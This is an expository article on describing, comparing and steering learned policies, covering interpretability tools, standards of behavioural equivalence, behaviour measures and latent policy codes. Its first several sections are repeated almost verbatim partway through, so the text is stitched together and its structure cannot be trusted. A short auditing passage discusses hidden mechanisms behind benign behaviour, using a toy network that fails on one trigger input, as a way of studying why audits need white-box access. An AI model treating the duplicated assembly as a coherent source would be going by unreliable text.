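# Behavioural and mechanistic descriptions of learned policies, and their use for steering

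## Two ways to describe a learned policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most policies today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical elements joined by connections. Training sets the strengths of these connections, called weights. Such a network may move a robot arm, play a board game or write text. A behavioural description covers the policy's inputs, its outputs and their consequences, without examining the network's internal parts. A mechanistic description covers those parts and how they cause the outputs.

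Networks that act alike in every situation may still reach their actions through different internal steps, so one behavioural description can fit networks with different mechanistic descriptions. Philosophers of mind call the general idea multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that creatures with very different nervous systems could all feel pain, so pain cannot be one particular physical state. For neural networks, the practical question is whether a finding about how one network works holds for another that does the same job.

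### Policies, including language models

The usual notation is π(a|s), the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy this way, as a conditional distribution over actions. If a delivery robot's policy gives 0.9 to "turn left" at some junction, the robot turns left there nine times in ten. Where the sensors cover only part of the surroundings, s stands for the current observation or the whole history of observations. A policy that depends on history needs a memory. Under the definition in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025), two policies that act the same can be equivalent even if they update their memories by different rules.

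A language model fits the definition without any stretching. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, spell out the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus every token (a word or a piece of one) generated so far, the action is the next token, and the only thing that happens in the "environment" is that the text grows by that token. The model's last step already produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, nobody has to build a separate policy on top. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the token probabilities:

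π(y|x) = π(y₀|x) · π(y₁|x, y₀) · π(y₂|x, y₀, y₁) · …

A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36.

Strictly speaking, though, the same weights can define two different policies when run in different software. Developers often train a model with one piece of software and generate text with another, and Han and Hu note that identical weights can give different token probabilities in the two. The differences per token may be small, but they compound over a response.

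### The parts inside

A unit is a single internal element of a network: a neuron, a channel in an image-processing network, or an attention head, the component of a language model that moves information between token positions. An activation is the value a unit takes on a given input, and the activations of a layer form a vector. An activation direction is any weighted combination of units, such as half of unit 1 minus half of unit 2, treated as an axis of the network's internal state.

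Directions matter because single neurons often make poor units of explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. Researchers try to recover those features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expands an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers and rebuilds the vector from that list, under a penalty that keeps most entries at zero. The few active entries are candidate features, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such a decomposition is not unique.

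A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher thinks carries out one computation. A well-known example is a group of attention heads that picks out the indirect object of a sentence.

Researchers test claims about these parts in several ways. A probe is a simple model trained to read some quantity from the activations, such as the position of a piece on a board. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it to produce its output. To find out what the output depends on, researchers have to change the activations. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average. An interchange intervention replaces some activations with those that a different input produces. Bereska and Gavves illustrate it with a model that completes phrases about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on the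 Colosseum and stores the activations, then runs it on the Eiffel Tower twice, first unchanged and then with one stored activation put in. If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, that activation was enough to carry the location.

Steering means changing what a trained policy does without fully retraining it. One can steer through the policy's inputs, for example with a well-chosen prompt, or through its activations, for example by adding a steering vector, which is a fixed vector that pushes behaviour in a chosen direction.

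The results of these interventions need interpretation. After researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input, so a small effect does not prove that the head did little. A large effect proves that the component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

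### What "same behaviour" can mean

The strictest standard is full agreement, which requires π₁(a|s) = π₂(a|s) for every action a and every possible input s, including inputs that nobody will ever supply. No experiment that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish two policies that meet this standard. One can prove full agreement for a small network with a known formula, but testing cannot establish it for a language model, because even a modest vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁸ different four-token prompts.

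A weaker standard is agreement on visited states. Han and Hu write d(s) for the expected number of times a policy reaches state s, and two policies agree in this sense if their action probabilities match wherever d(s) is above zero. If both start from the same situations in the same environment, they act alike at the first step, so they reach the same states, act alike there too, and continue this way. An observer can therefore watch them for years without learning that they would differ in other states. For example, a driving policy and a copy of it that brakes wrongly in snow would behave the same in a town where it never snows.

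Actual tests cover even less, because they sample only some states. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that high similarity on one set of inputs may only reflect that the inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences. A claim that two policies are equivalent should therefore specify the tests used. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) defines equivalence between two policies up to a tolerance ε and relative to a chosen set of test conditions.

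The loosest standard is an equal score on the task, meaning the same average reward, win rate or accuracy. I suspect most people have this standard in mind when they compare systems.

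## Two ways to describe a learned policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most policies today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical elements joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) come from training. Such a network may move a robot arm, play a board game or write text. A behavioural description of a policy covers its inputs, its outputs and their consequences, but not the network's internal parts. A mechanistic description covers those parts and how they cause the outputs.

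Two networks can share a behavioural description but differ in their mechanistic one, because networks that act alike in every situation may still reach their actions through different internal steps. Philosophers of mind call the general idea multiple realisability. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that creatures with very different nervous systems could all feel pain, and that pain therefore cannot be one particular physical state. For neural networks, the more practical question is whether a finding about how one network works also holds for another that does the same job.

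### Policies, including language models

A policy π is usually written as π(a|s), the probability that it gives to action a in state s. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as this conditional distribution over actions. If a delivery robot's policy gives 0.9 to "turn left" at some junction, the robot turns left there nine times in ten. Where the sensors cover only part of the surroundings, s stands for the current observation or the whole history of observations. A policy that depends on history needs a memory. Two policies that update their memories by different rules but act the same are equivalent under the definition in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025).

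A language model fits the definition without any stretching. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, spell out the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus every token (a word or a piece of one) generated so far, the action is the next token, and all that happens in the "environment" is that the text grows by that token. The model's last step already produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, nobody has to build a separate policy on top. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the token probabilities:

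π(y|x) = π(y₀|x) · π(y₁|x, y₀) · π(y₂|x, y₀, y₁) · …

A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36.

Strictly speaking, a policy depends on the software that runs the model as well as on the model's weights. Developers often train a model with one piece of software and generate text with another, and Han and Hu note that identical weights can give different token probabilities in the two. The differences per token may be small, but they multiply over the length of a response.

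### The parts inside

A unit is a single internal element of a network: a neuron, a channel in an image-processing network, or an attention head (the component of a language model that moves information between token positions). An activation is the value a unit takes on a given input, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. An activation direction is any weighted combination of the layer's units, such as half of unit 1 minus half of unit 2, treated as an axis of the network's internal state.

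Directions matter because single neurons are often hard to interpret. For example, one neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). A common hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expands an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers and rebuilds the vector from that list, under a penalty that keeps most entries at zero. The few active entries are candidate features, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that such a decomposition is not unique.

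A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one computation. A well-known example is a group of attention heads that identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

Researchers have several tools for testing claims about these parts. A probe is a simple model that they train to read some quantity from the activations, such as the position of a piece on a board. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it to produce its output. To find out what the output depends on, researchers have to change the activations. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average. An interchange intervention replaces some activations with those that a different input produces. In an example from Bereska and Gavves, a model names the city where a landmark is located. Researchers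 run the model on the Colosseum and store the activations, then run it on the Eiffel Tower with one of the stored activations put in. If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, that activation was enough to carry the location.

Steering means changing what a trained policy does without fully retraining it, either through its inputs, as with a well-chosen prompt, or through its activations. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the activations to push behaviour a certain way.

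When researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, to a degree that varies by input, so a small effect does not prove that the head did little. A large effect proves that a component matters but does not show what it does, a distinction Hu and colleagues describe as causal relevance versus causal role.

### What "same behaviour" can mean

The strictest standard is full agreement, meaning that π₁(a|s) = π₂(a|s) for every action a and every possible input s, even those nobody will ever supply. No experiment that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish two such policies. One can prove full agreement for a small network with a known formula, but one cannot establish it for a language model by testing, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁸ different four-token prompts.

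A weaker standard is agreement on visited states. Han and Hu write d(s) for the expected number of times a policy reaches state s, and two policies agree in this sense if their action probabilities match wherever d(s) is above zero. If both start from the same situations in the same environment, they act alike at the first step, so they arrive at the same states and act alike there too, and this continues at every later step. An observer could therefore watch them for years without learning that they would differ in states they don't reach. For example, a driving policy and a copy of it that brakes wrongly in snow would agree in this sense in a town where it never snows.

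Actual tests establish even less, because they sample only some states. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn that high similarity on one set of inputs may only reflect that the inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences. A claim that two policies are equivalent should therefore specify the tests used. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) defines equivalence up to a tolerance ε and relative to a chosen set of test conditions.

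The loosest standard is an equal score on the task, such as the same average reward, win rate or accuracy. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give two examples from robot control of how loose this is. In one, a controller that can only switch its motors fully on or fully off earns the same reward as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although such control can damage a physical machine. In the other, simple oscillators that take no sensor readings compete with learned walking policies. When the sensors are noisy, the learned policies perform much worse, while the oscillators keep working.

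If two policies agree in every state, they agree in the states they visit, and therefore have the same expected score. Neither implication holds in reverse. This matters when somebody reports that networks with the same behaviour have different internal mechanisms. If "same behaviour" meant equal accuracy, the networks may have been doing different things. Policies can be compared more finely than by score, for instance with what Rachum and colleagues call behaviour measures, which turn a policy's action probabilities into a number for one particular habit.

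### What "different mechanism" can mean

In the mildest case, two networks that compute the same function differ only in the order of their units. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, an offset bⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ, and the output is the sum over j of aⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where σ is a fixed function applied at each unit. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so reordering the units along with their weights and offsets leaves the function unchanged, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) treats this as one of many symmetries that preserve the function. Few people would call a reordered network a different mechanism, but reordering is enough to make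 any claim of the form "unit 7 detects edges" unreliable for a second network.

A change of directions goes further, since every unit may then hold a mixture of the old ones. If a layer's activation vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the next layer begins by multiplying by M⁻¹, the output stays the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) grants that such a map does not appear to change how a network operates, but gives two reasons to take it into account. Training is sensitive to the map, and a similarity measure that ignores all such maps becomes useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, because it gives every representation the same result. The freedom to change directions is also limited, because M and M⁻¹ cancel only if no nonlinear function is applied between them, and most layers apply one to each unit separately.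 This makes the units special compared with other directions, which Bereska and Gavves call a privileged basis.

Networks can also produce the same outputs using different algorithms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives an example in modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with p hours. One system uses a lookup table that stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, while the other applies a single cyclic rule to all pairs. They give the same answers with the same confidence, but altering one stored answer can leave the others unchanged, whereas altering the rule affects many answers together. The two systems also differ in how many independent adjustments they allow. Each set of scores for the p possible answers allows p − 1, because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The table has a set of scores for each of the p² pairs, while the rule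 has just one set, so with p = 5 the table allows 100 adjustments and the rule allows 4.

Training can produce differences of this kind without anyone designing them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the training settings or starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different procedures for modular addition, sometimes several in one network. In the "Clock" procedure, the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. The "Pizza" procedure is less intuitive. How different the procedures are depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task.

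We therefore need a test to distinguish a change of directions from a change of algorithm. A reasonable test is whether a fixed two-way translation can match every intervention on either network with an intervention on the other that has the same effect. The lookup table and the cyclic rule fail this test because, although altering all the table's entries can reproduce any change to the rule, a change to a single entry has no counterpart in the rule.

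### Two networks that add

A pair of very small networks passes the test. Both take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and both have two hidden units.

- Network A: h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, output = h₁ + h₂.
- Network B: h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, output = h₁.

Each of them outputs x₁ + x₂ on every input. (To make them policies, let the output set the probability of some action; equal outputs then give equal probabilities.) This is full agreement, so no behavioural experiment can tell A from B. Interventions on the hidden layer can. With the input (3, 5):

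| | Network A: hidden layer, output | Network B: hidden layer, output |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (3, 5), 8 | (8, −2), 8 |
| Add 1 to h₂ | (3, 6), 9 | (8, −1), 8 |
| Ablate h₂ (set it to 0) | (3, 0), 3 | (8, 0), 8 |
| Take h₂ from the input (10, 20) | (3, 20), 23 | (8, −10), 8 |

Adding 1 to h₂ changes A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged, whatever the input. A researcher who found that the second hidden unit drives A's output would therefore be wrong to conclude the same about B. B's second unit also contains information that the network does not use. A probe could read x₁ − x₂ from it perfectly, but the output does not depend on the unit.

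Edits to A's hidden layer can be translated into edits to B's because B's hidden vector is always a linear function of A's, namely (h₁, h₂) → (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂), which sends (3, 5) to (8, −2). Adding (d₁, d₂) to A's hidden layer raises A's output by d₁ + d₂. The same map turns this edit into (d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂), which raises B's output by the same amount, because B's output is its first hidden unit. For example, adding 1 to A's h₂ is the edit (0, 1), which becomes (1, −1) in B and gives a hidden vector of (9, −3) and an output of 9. The interchange intervention can be translated in the same way. A's patched state (3, 20) becomes (23, −17) in B, and both networks output 23.

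The map has an inverse, so one can also go from B to A. Adding 1 to B's idle second unit corresponds to adding ½ to A's h₁ and subtracting ½ from its h₂, which leaves A's output at 8. A therefore also has an idle direction, but it does not line up with a unit. The two networks run the same algorithm using different directions.

Although B adds in its first layer and A in its second, the sum is already present in A's hidden layer, along the direction (1, 1), and every experiment on one hidden layer has an exact counterpart on the other. The order of steps can still count as a difference between the algorithms for someone who cares about when the sum first appears as the value of a single unit. The looseness is not limited to this pair. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analyse two-layer linear networks in general and find that similar function and similar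 internal representation can occur without each other.

### What the descriptions are for

How much any of this matters depends on one's purpose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network has no single correct decomposition into parts, and that one should judge a decomposition by how well it serves the purpose at hand. The relevant purposes here are control, understanding and auditing.

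Controlling a policy requires a handle, meaning something one can change that has a predictable effect on behaviour over the inputs that matter, with tolerable side effects. The steering vector (0, 1) is a good handle on network A, even if its user doesn't know why it works, but it has no effect on network B until someone translates it for that network. Adding 1 to the input x₁, by contrast, raises the output of both networks by 1. More generally, any change of input has the same effect on any two policies that give the same output for every input. The argument for intervening inside the network must therefore be that some effects are hard to produce by changing the input.

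Understanding a policy takes more than being able to steer it. An explanation should state what the parts do and how they depend on one another, and it should predict the results of untried interventions. Preferably, it should also stay true when the units are reshuffled or the directions are changed. "The second unit matters" fails this test, while "the output depends on the sum and ignores the difference" holds for both A and B. Behaviour is still evidence for such explanations. Williams and colleagues point out that errors in edge cases and patterns of breakdown can indicate one algorithm rather than another, much as sensor noise distinguished the oscillators from the learned walkers. Behaviour fails to distinguish two algorithms only when they behave identically in every case.

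Auditors have the hardest job because they want to rule something out. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the question in an audit as "whether a hidden mechanism lies behind benign behavior". Finding one reliable way to steer the model, or explaining one circuit well, does not settle that question, since the hidden mechanism may be in another part of the network. Auditors need coverage, with a known limit on the chance of error. Whether they can get it depends heavily on their access to the model. Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes the weights and activations.

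A third network, C, is a copy of A except that it outputs 0 whenever x₁ is exactly 48,613. An auditor with only black-box access would discover this only by happening to test that number. With white-box access, the auditor could find the extra part that checks for it, provided the network is small enough to search or the part is easy to recognise. The auditor need not worry about the difference between A and B, because they give the same output for every input.

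## Comparing policies by what they do

Two driving policies can earn the same reward even though one follows other cars much more closely. Telling them apart requires measuring the behaviour as well as the reward. Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function m that takes a policy π and returns a single number m(π), where a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Their tailgating measure is the average of 1 − π(slower|o), the probability that the policy does anything other than slow down, over a set of observations o in which another car is close ahead. A policy that slows down nine times in ten in these situations gets 0.1, and one that slows down twice in ten gets 0.8.

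Averages like this can reveal faults that can't be seen in single actions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests. Any one of these choices could be reasonable, so the fault is visible only in the rate.

The idea comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program varies a population of candidate solutions at random and keeps the better ones. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described policies with a function that turns each policy into a list of numbers, using a different function for each domain. A search program could then favour candidates whose numbers were unusual, even if their scores were no higher. Rachum and colleagues use the same kind of function to state precisely which behaviour somebody wants explained. They propose adapting three existing explanation methods to this purpose but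 do not implement the adaptations.

In their examples, the observations are fixed in advance and the measure depends only on action probabilities, not on the consequences of the actions. One can therefore compute it without running the policy in its environment, and calculate how a small change to each weight would alter it. But somebody has to choose the observations. If overtaking is measured as the probability of changing lanes when the next car is 20 metres ahead, a policy that usually changes lanes at 10 metres would get a low value even though it overtakes frequently. In a highway simulator, Rachum and colleagues built a collision measure from six hand-picked observations in which the agent steered or accelerated and crashed two steps later. They note that many other measures could express the same behaviour.

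### Actions or visited states

Comparing actions can mislead even when the observations are chosen carefully, because what an action leads to depends on the environment. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, demonstrate this with pairs of policies in small grid worlds. In one world, the two policies behave identically wherever they can go but differ in squares that neither can reach, so comparing actions over all squares gives a large difference between agents that an observer could not tell apart. In another, the policies differ in very few actions, but only one of them ever gets through a doorway to the other side. If the environment becomes so noisy that both agents wander at random, their chosen actions still differ as much as before.

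Their alternative is to describe a policy by the states it visits. They borrow a technique from speaker recognition:

1. Run all the policies, pool the states they visit, and fit a set of bell-shaped clouds to the pool.
2. For each policy, move the centre of each cloud towards that policy's own states in the region.
3. Join the adjusted centres into one long list of numbers, called a policy supervector.

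How far each centre moves depends on how much data the policy supplies. If n of the policy's states belong to a cloud, the new centre is α times their average plus (1 − α) times the old centre, with α = n/(n + 16) in the experiments. For example, 48 states give α = 0.75, so the centre moves three quarters of the way towards their average. If the policy never visits a region, the centre there does not move.

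Kanervisto and colleagues used supervectors to compare roughly 30,000 policies from several training algorithms. Evolutionary algorithms covered a wide range of behaviours, while runs of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update may change the policy, traced thin paths in the more complicated environments. One would expect such paths if the limit works, which is some reassurance that supervectors capture something real. However, the method requires every policy to run in the same environment, and it discards the order of the states. If the recorded state is only a position, a robot that circles a room clockwise looks the same as one that circles anticlockwise. In a grid world with doorway-like actions, using supervectors to limit updates during training also worked less well than using a limit based on actions.

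### How far runs of one algorithm differ

A third approach compares actions, but only in states that the policies themselves visit. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it to measure how much behaviour varies when one repeats the same training with different random seeds. They pool the states from test runs of all the resulting policies and compute, for each pair of policies and each state, the symmetric divergence

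½[KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁)], where KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a)·ln(p(a)/q(a)).

The divergence between two policies is zero in a state where their action probabilities are identical. With two possible actions, policies that move right with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 have a divergence of about 0.13, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.76. The divergence is then averaged over states and pairs of policies.

The experiment covered 18 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs per task for each of two reinforcement learning algorithms. Both algorithms reached high returns (total reward over an episode), but the divergences between their runs were very large. In one task, a simulated cheetah has to run. Hussing and colleagues started three policies, trained separately with the same algorithm and reward, from the same position and found that their gaits differed. One began with a small hop, another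 walked, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

Hussing and colleagues also found a way to reduce the variation. In the idealised version of these algorithms, a policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's estimated future reward and α, the temperature, sets how random the policy is. Two runs produce different policies because their estimates of Q differ. They prove that if both runs use an α at least as large as the biggest difference between their estimates divided by κ, the divergence is at most 2κ. For example, if the estimates differ by up to 0.5, a temperature of 5 keeps the divergence to at most 0.2. Other runs' estimates aren't available during a single run, so the practical method, QED, uses the disagreement between two value networks within that run instead.

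QED cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and all the cheetah policies trained with it began with the same wide jump. At the strictest setting, returns fell by roughly 5% for the more stable algorithm and by more than 10% for the other.

QED makes policies more random, and randomness alone lowers this divergence, so the hundredfold figure does not show a hundredfold change in how the policies move. In tasks like these, each policy gives a bell curve over possible motor commands. If two curves have the same spread σ and their means differ by δ, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²). With δ = 0.5, widening the spread from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the divergence from 50 to 0.5 without bringing the means any closer. To check for this, Hussing and colleagues measured the distance between the policies' actions over 100-step runs. That distance also dropped considerably, so the policies did become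 more alike.

### Finding a behavioural subspace

Pairwise distances measure how far apart policies are, but not in what ways they differ. To find that out, we can look for a behavioural subspace, a small set of axes that captures most of the differences within a group of policies. For example, we can describe four policies that can move left or right by listing the probability that each moves right in three reference states.

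| Policy | Probability of moving right | Minus the average | Position t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4, −0.4) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.7, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | (−0.4, −0.4, 0.4) | −0.4 |

The average policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it from each row gives the third column. The next step is to find the direction along which these remainders vary most, which is what principal component analysis does. Here the answer is visible by eye, since every remainder is a multiple of (1, 1, −1). The variance of the probabilities is 0.1 in each state, so the total is 0.3, and all of it lies on this one axis. Every policy in the group can be written as

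(0.5, 0.5, 0.5) + t·(1, 1, −1),

and the single number t replaces three probabilities without any loss. With real policies some variation is left over, and researchers keep as many axes as they need to make the remainder small.

The meaning of the axis depends on the states. If an object is on the right in states 1 and 2 and on the left in state 3, then Policy 1 moves towards the object 90% of the time in every state, and Policy 4 moves away from it 90% of the time. One could then call t the tendency to approach. This name doesn't follow from the calculation, and it would be wrong if the three states contained different objects.

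The axis is also specific to these four policies. A fifth policy with probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) differs from the average by (0.4, −0.4, 0), which is perpendicular to (1, 1, −1), so its position on the axis is t = 0. Reconstructing the policy from that position gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state.

### How reference states create and hide axes

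If we add a fourth reference state, in which the original policies move right with probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, policies 1 and 4 act alike in that state even though they were at opposite ends of the axis. The differences in this state are uncorrelated with t, so a second axis appears, (0, 0, 0, 1), with a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.3 for the first. A researcher who compared the same policies in only the first three states would conclude that they differ in only one respect.

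How often a state occurs in the reference set also matters. If the fourth state appears ten times, as it might if we sample states from recordings where it is common, the variance along its axis rises to 1.6. The "main" difference between the policies is then their behaviour in the fourth state, and approach versus avoidance comes second.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the fourth state. If no policy ever reaches it, the second axis, like the unreachable squares in the grid worlds of Kanervisto and colleagues, captures a difference that has no effect on what the agents do. Rachum and colleagues add that training may leave a policy with arbitrary actions in states it never visits, which makes it hard to find observations that are fair to hundreds of different policies. Hussing and colleagues avoid the problem by using only states from the policies' own test runs, and they argue that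 this measures the variation that occurs in use. This suits their question, but it means they compare each training algorithm on a different set of states. It also hides differences that would appear only in unusual conditions. Test runs in a town without snow, for example, would miss the driving policy's faulty braking, so an auditor would want the reference set to include snowy states.

### Learned policy codes

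The differences between real policies are seldom linear, so researchers train neural networks to find a more flexible description. An encoder turns a policy into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder turns a code back into a policy. The set of possible codes is called the latent space.

Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, hypothesise that the variety of possible behaviours depends mostly on the environment and hardly at all on the size of the network. For each environment they generated between 10,000 and 100,000 policies without using reward, and kept the ones whose actions differed most from those of their nearest neighbours. Their encoder takes a policy's weights as input, and their decoder outputs a full set of weights. Training penalises the two networks only for differences in action between the original policy and the rebuilt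 one on a sample of states, so the decoder can produce entirely different weights as long as the actions match.

One of the environments is a car in a valley that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. To test the codes, Tenedini and colleagues compared the returns of decoded policies with those of policies in the training set. A value of 1 means that the decoded policies did equally well. These are the averages over three repetitions for the largest networks, which have around 100,000 weights, with 50,000 generated policies:

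| Task | One-number code | Two numbers | Three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the top of the right-hand hill | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Keep a high speed | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Stay high up | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The maximum compression is 121,801 to 1. The results in the last row are weak because few policies in the training set stayed high up, which left little of the latent space to represent that behaviour.

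Large networks did not need longer codes than small ones, which supports the hypothesis. Network size still affected recovery. With three-number codes on the speed task, recovery was only 0.44 for networks with about ten weights, compared with 0.93 for medium networks and 1.00 for large ones. Recovery also depended on the environment. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a running figure, five-number codes recovered about half of the performance on front flips and backflips, and 16-number codes recovered all of it. Some ratios in these harder environments were far above 1, but their margins of error were very wide, so they are weak evidence that decoded policies can surpass the training set.

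An encoder can also work from recorded behaviour, so the policies need not share an architecture. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, trained agents on different trade-offs between objectives, such as running speed and energy use, and saved snapshots during training. This gave about 500 policies per environment. The HalfCheetah policies come from only eight training runs, so many are closely related. The encoder takes 32 pairs of a state and the action taken there, and produces a code of 32 numbers. A single decoder network takes the code and the current state and outputs action probabilities. An extra training objective places the codes of policies with similar returns near each other.

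In the reconstruction test on HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues encoded each policy's recorded behaviour, ran the decoder with the resulting code, and compared its return with the original policy's. The returns mostly differed by less than 10%. However, the test compares only returns, so a decoded policy could match the original's speed and energy use with a different gait. Hussing and colleagues' cheetah runs make this a realistic concern. A stricter test would compare the two policies' actions in the same states.

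In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) examine a further risk of working from recordings. They train an encoder on episodes from many policies, without labels for which policy produced each one. The code it produces for an episode should reflect π(a|s), how actions depend on states, but the encoder may succeed by capturing only where the episode took place or which actions were frequent. With Formula One data, for instance, a code might separate drivers by the circuits in their recordings. Kang and Narasimhan therefore test the codes on states or action frequencies that differ from those in training, and for Formula One they hold out the Monaco Grand Prix.

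Kang and Narasimhan's method fits a code to each episode so that a shared network, given the code, reproduces the actions from the states. On the hardest version of a simulated hopping task, a simple classifier could identify the policy from the code every time, compared with 76% for the best of three alternatives. The method was also the most accurate at identifying Formula One drivers, but it reached only 19%. It did worse than some alternatives on chess players (50% against 70%) and on people operating robot arms (50% against 100%). Kang and Narasimhan attribute these losses to shortcuts that remain usable in those datasets, such as repeated chess positions. If so, the alternatives' high accuracy there doesn't show that their codes capture how the players choose moves. On the hopping task, the method was slightly worse than the best alternative at predicting actions, so the code that best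 identifies a policy is not necessarily the best one for predicting its actions.

### Steering by searching the latent space

One can steer with a latent space and its decoder by searching for a code with the desired properties and decoding a policy from it. In the example with four policies, one would choose t = 0.3 to make the agent approach the object 80% of the time. This code decodes to (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), a new policy that lies between Policies 1 and 2. None of the original four has these probabilities.

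Li and colleagues encode each policy as 32 numbers and search for a code that meets a request. After training and freezing the encoder, they train additional networks to predict a policy's returns from its code. In one case the search began at a fast but wasteful HalfCheetah policy, with a running return of about 8,000 and an energy return of about −4,000. They requested a running return of 6,000 with an energy return no lower than −3,000. The program repeatedly changed the code in the direction that brought the predicted returns closer to the request, until they met it. The agent didn't have to practise in the environment, and no network needed retraining.

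Over 100 requests of this type, the search found a suitable code 98% of the time, but suitability was judged by the predictors' estimates. When Li and colleagues ran the decoded policies, the running return missed its target by 11.67% on average, or about 700 for a target of 6,000. The policies violated the energy limit by only 0.13% on average. The search needed the codes to be arranged by return. In a latent space trained only to rebuild the policies, it succeeded for 11% of the requests, and the policies it found missed the running target by about 41%.

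The method needs a large and varied collection of policies or recordings, a decoder that rebuilds them faithfully and, for this kind of search, reliable predictors. The decoder and predictors can be trusted only near the training data. Even in the simple example, t = 0.6 would decode to (1.1, 1.1, −0.1), which are not probabilities. A neural decoder would give no such obvious sign of error. Li and colleagues compared two searches for the same request. One restricted each step to directions along which nearby training codes vary. The other had no such restriction and drifted into regions where the decoded policies stopped behaving coherently and the predicted returns no longer matched the real ones, so the predictors alone would not have revealed the problem.

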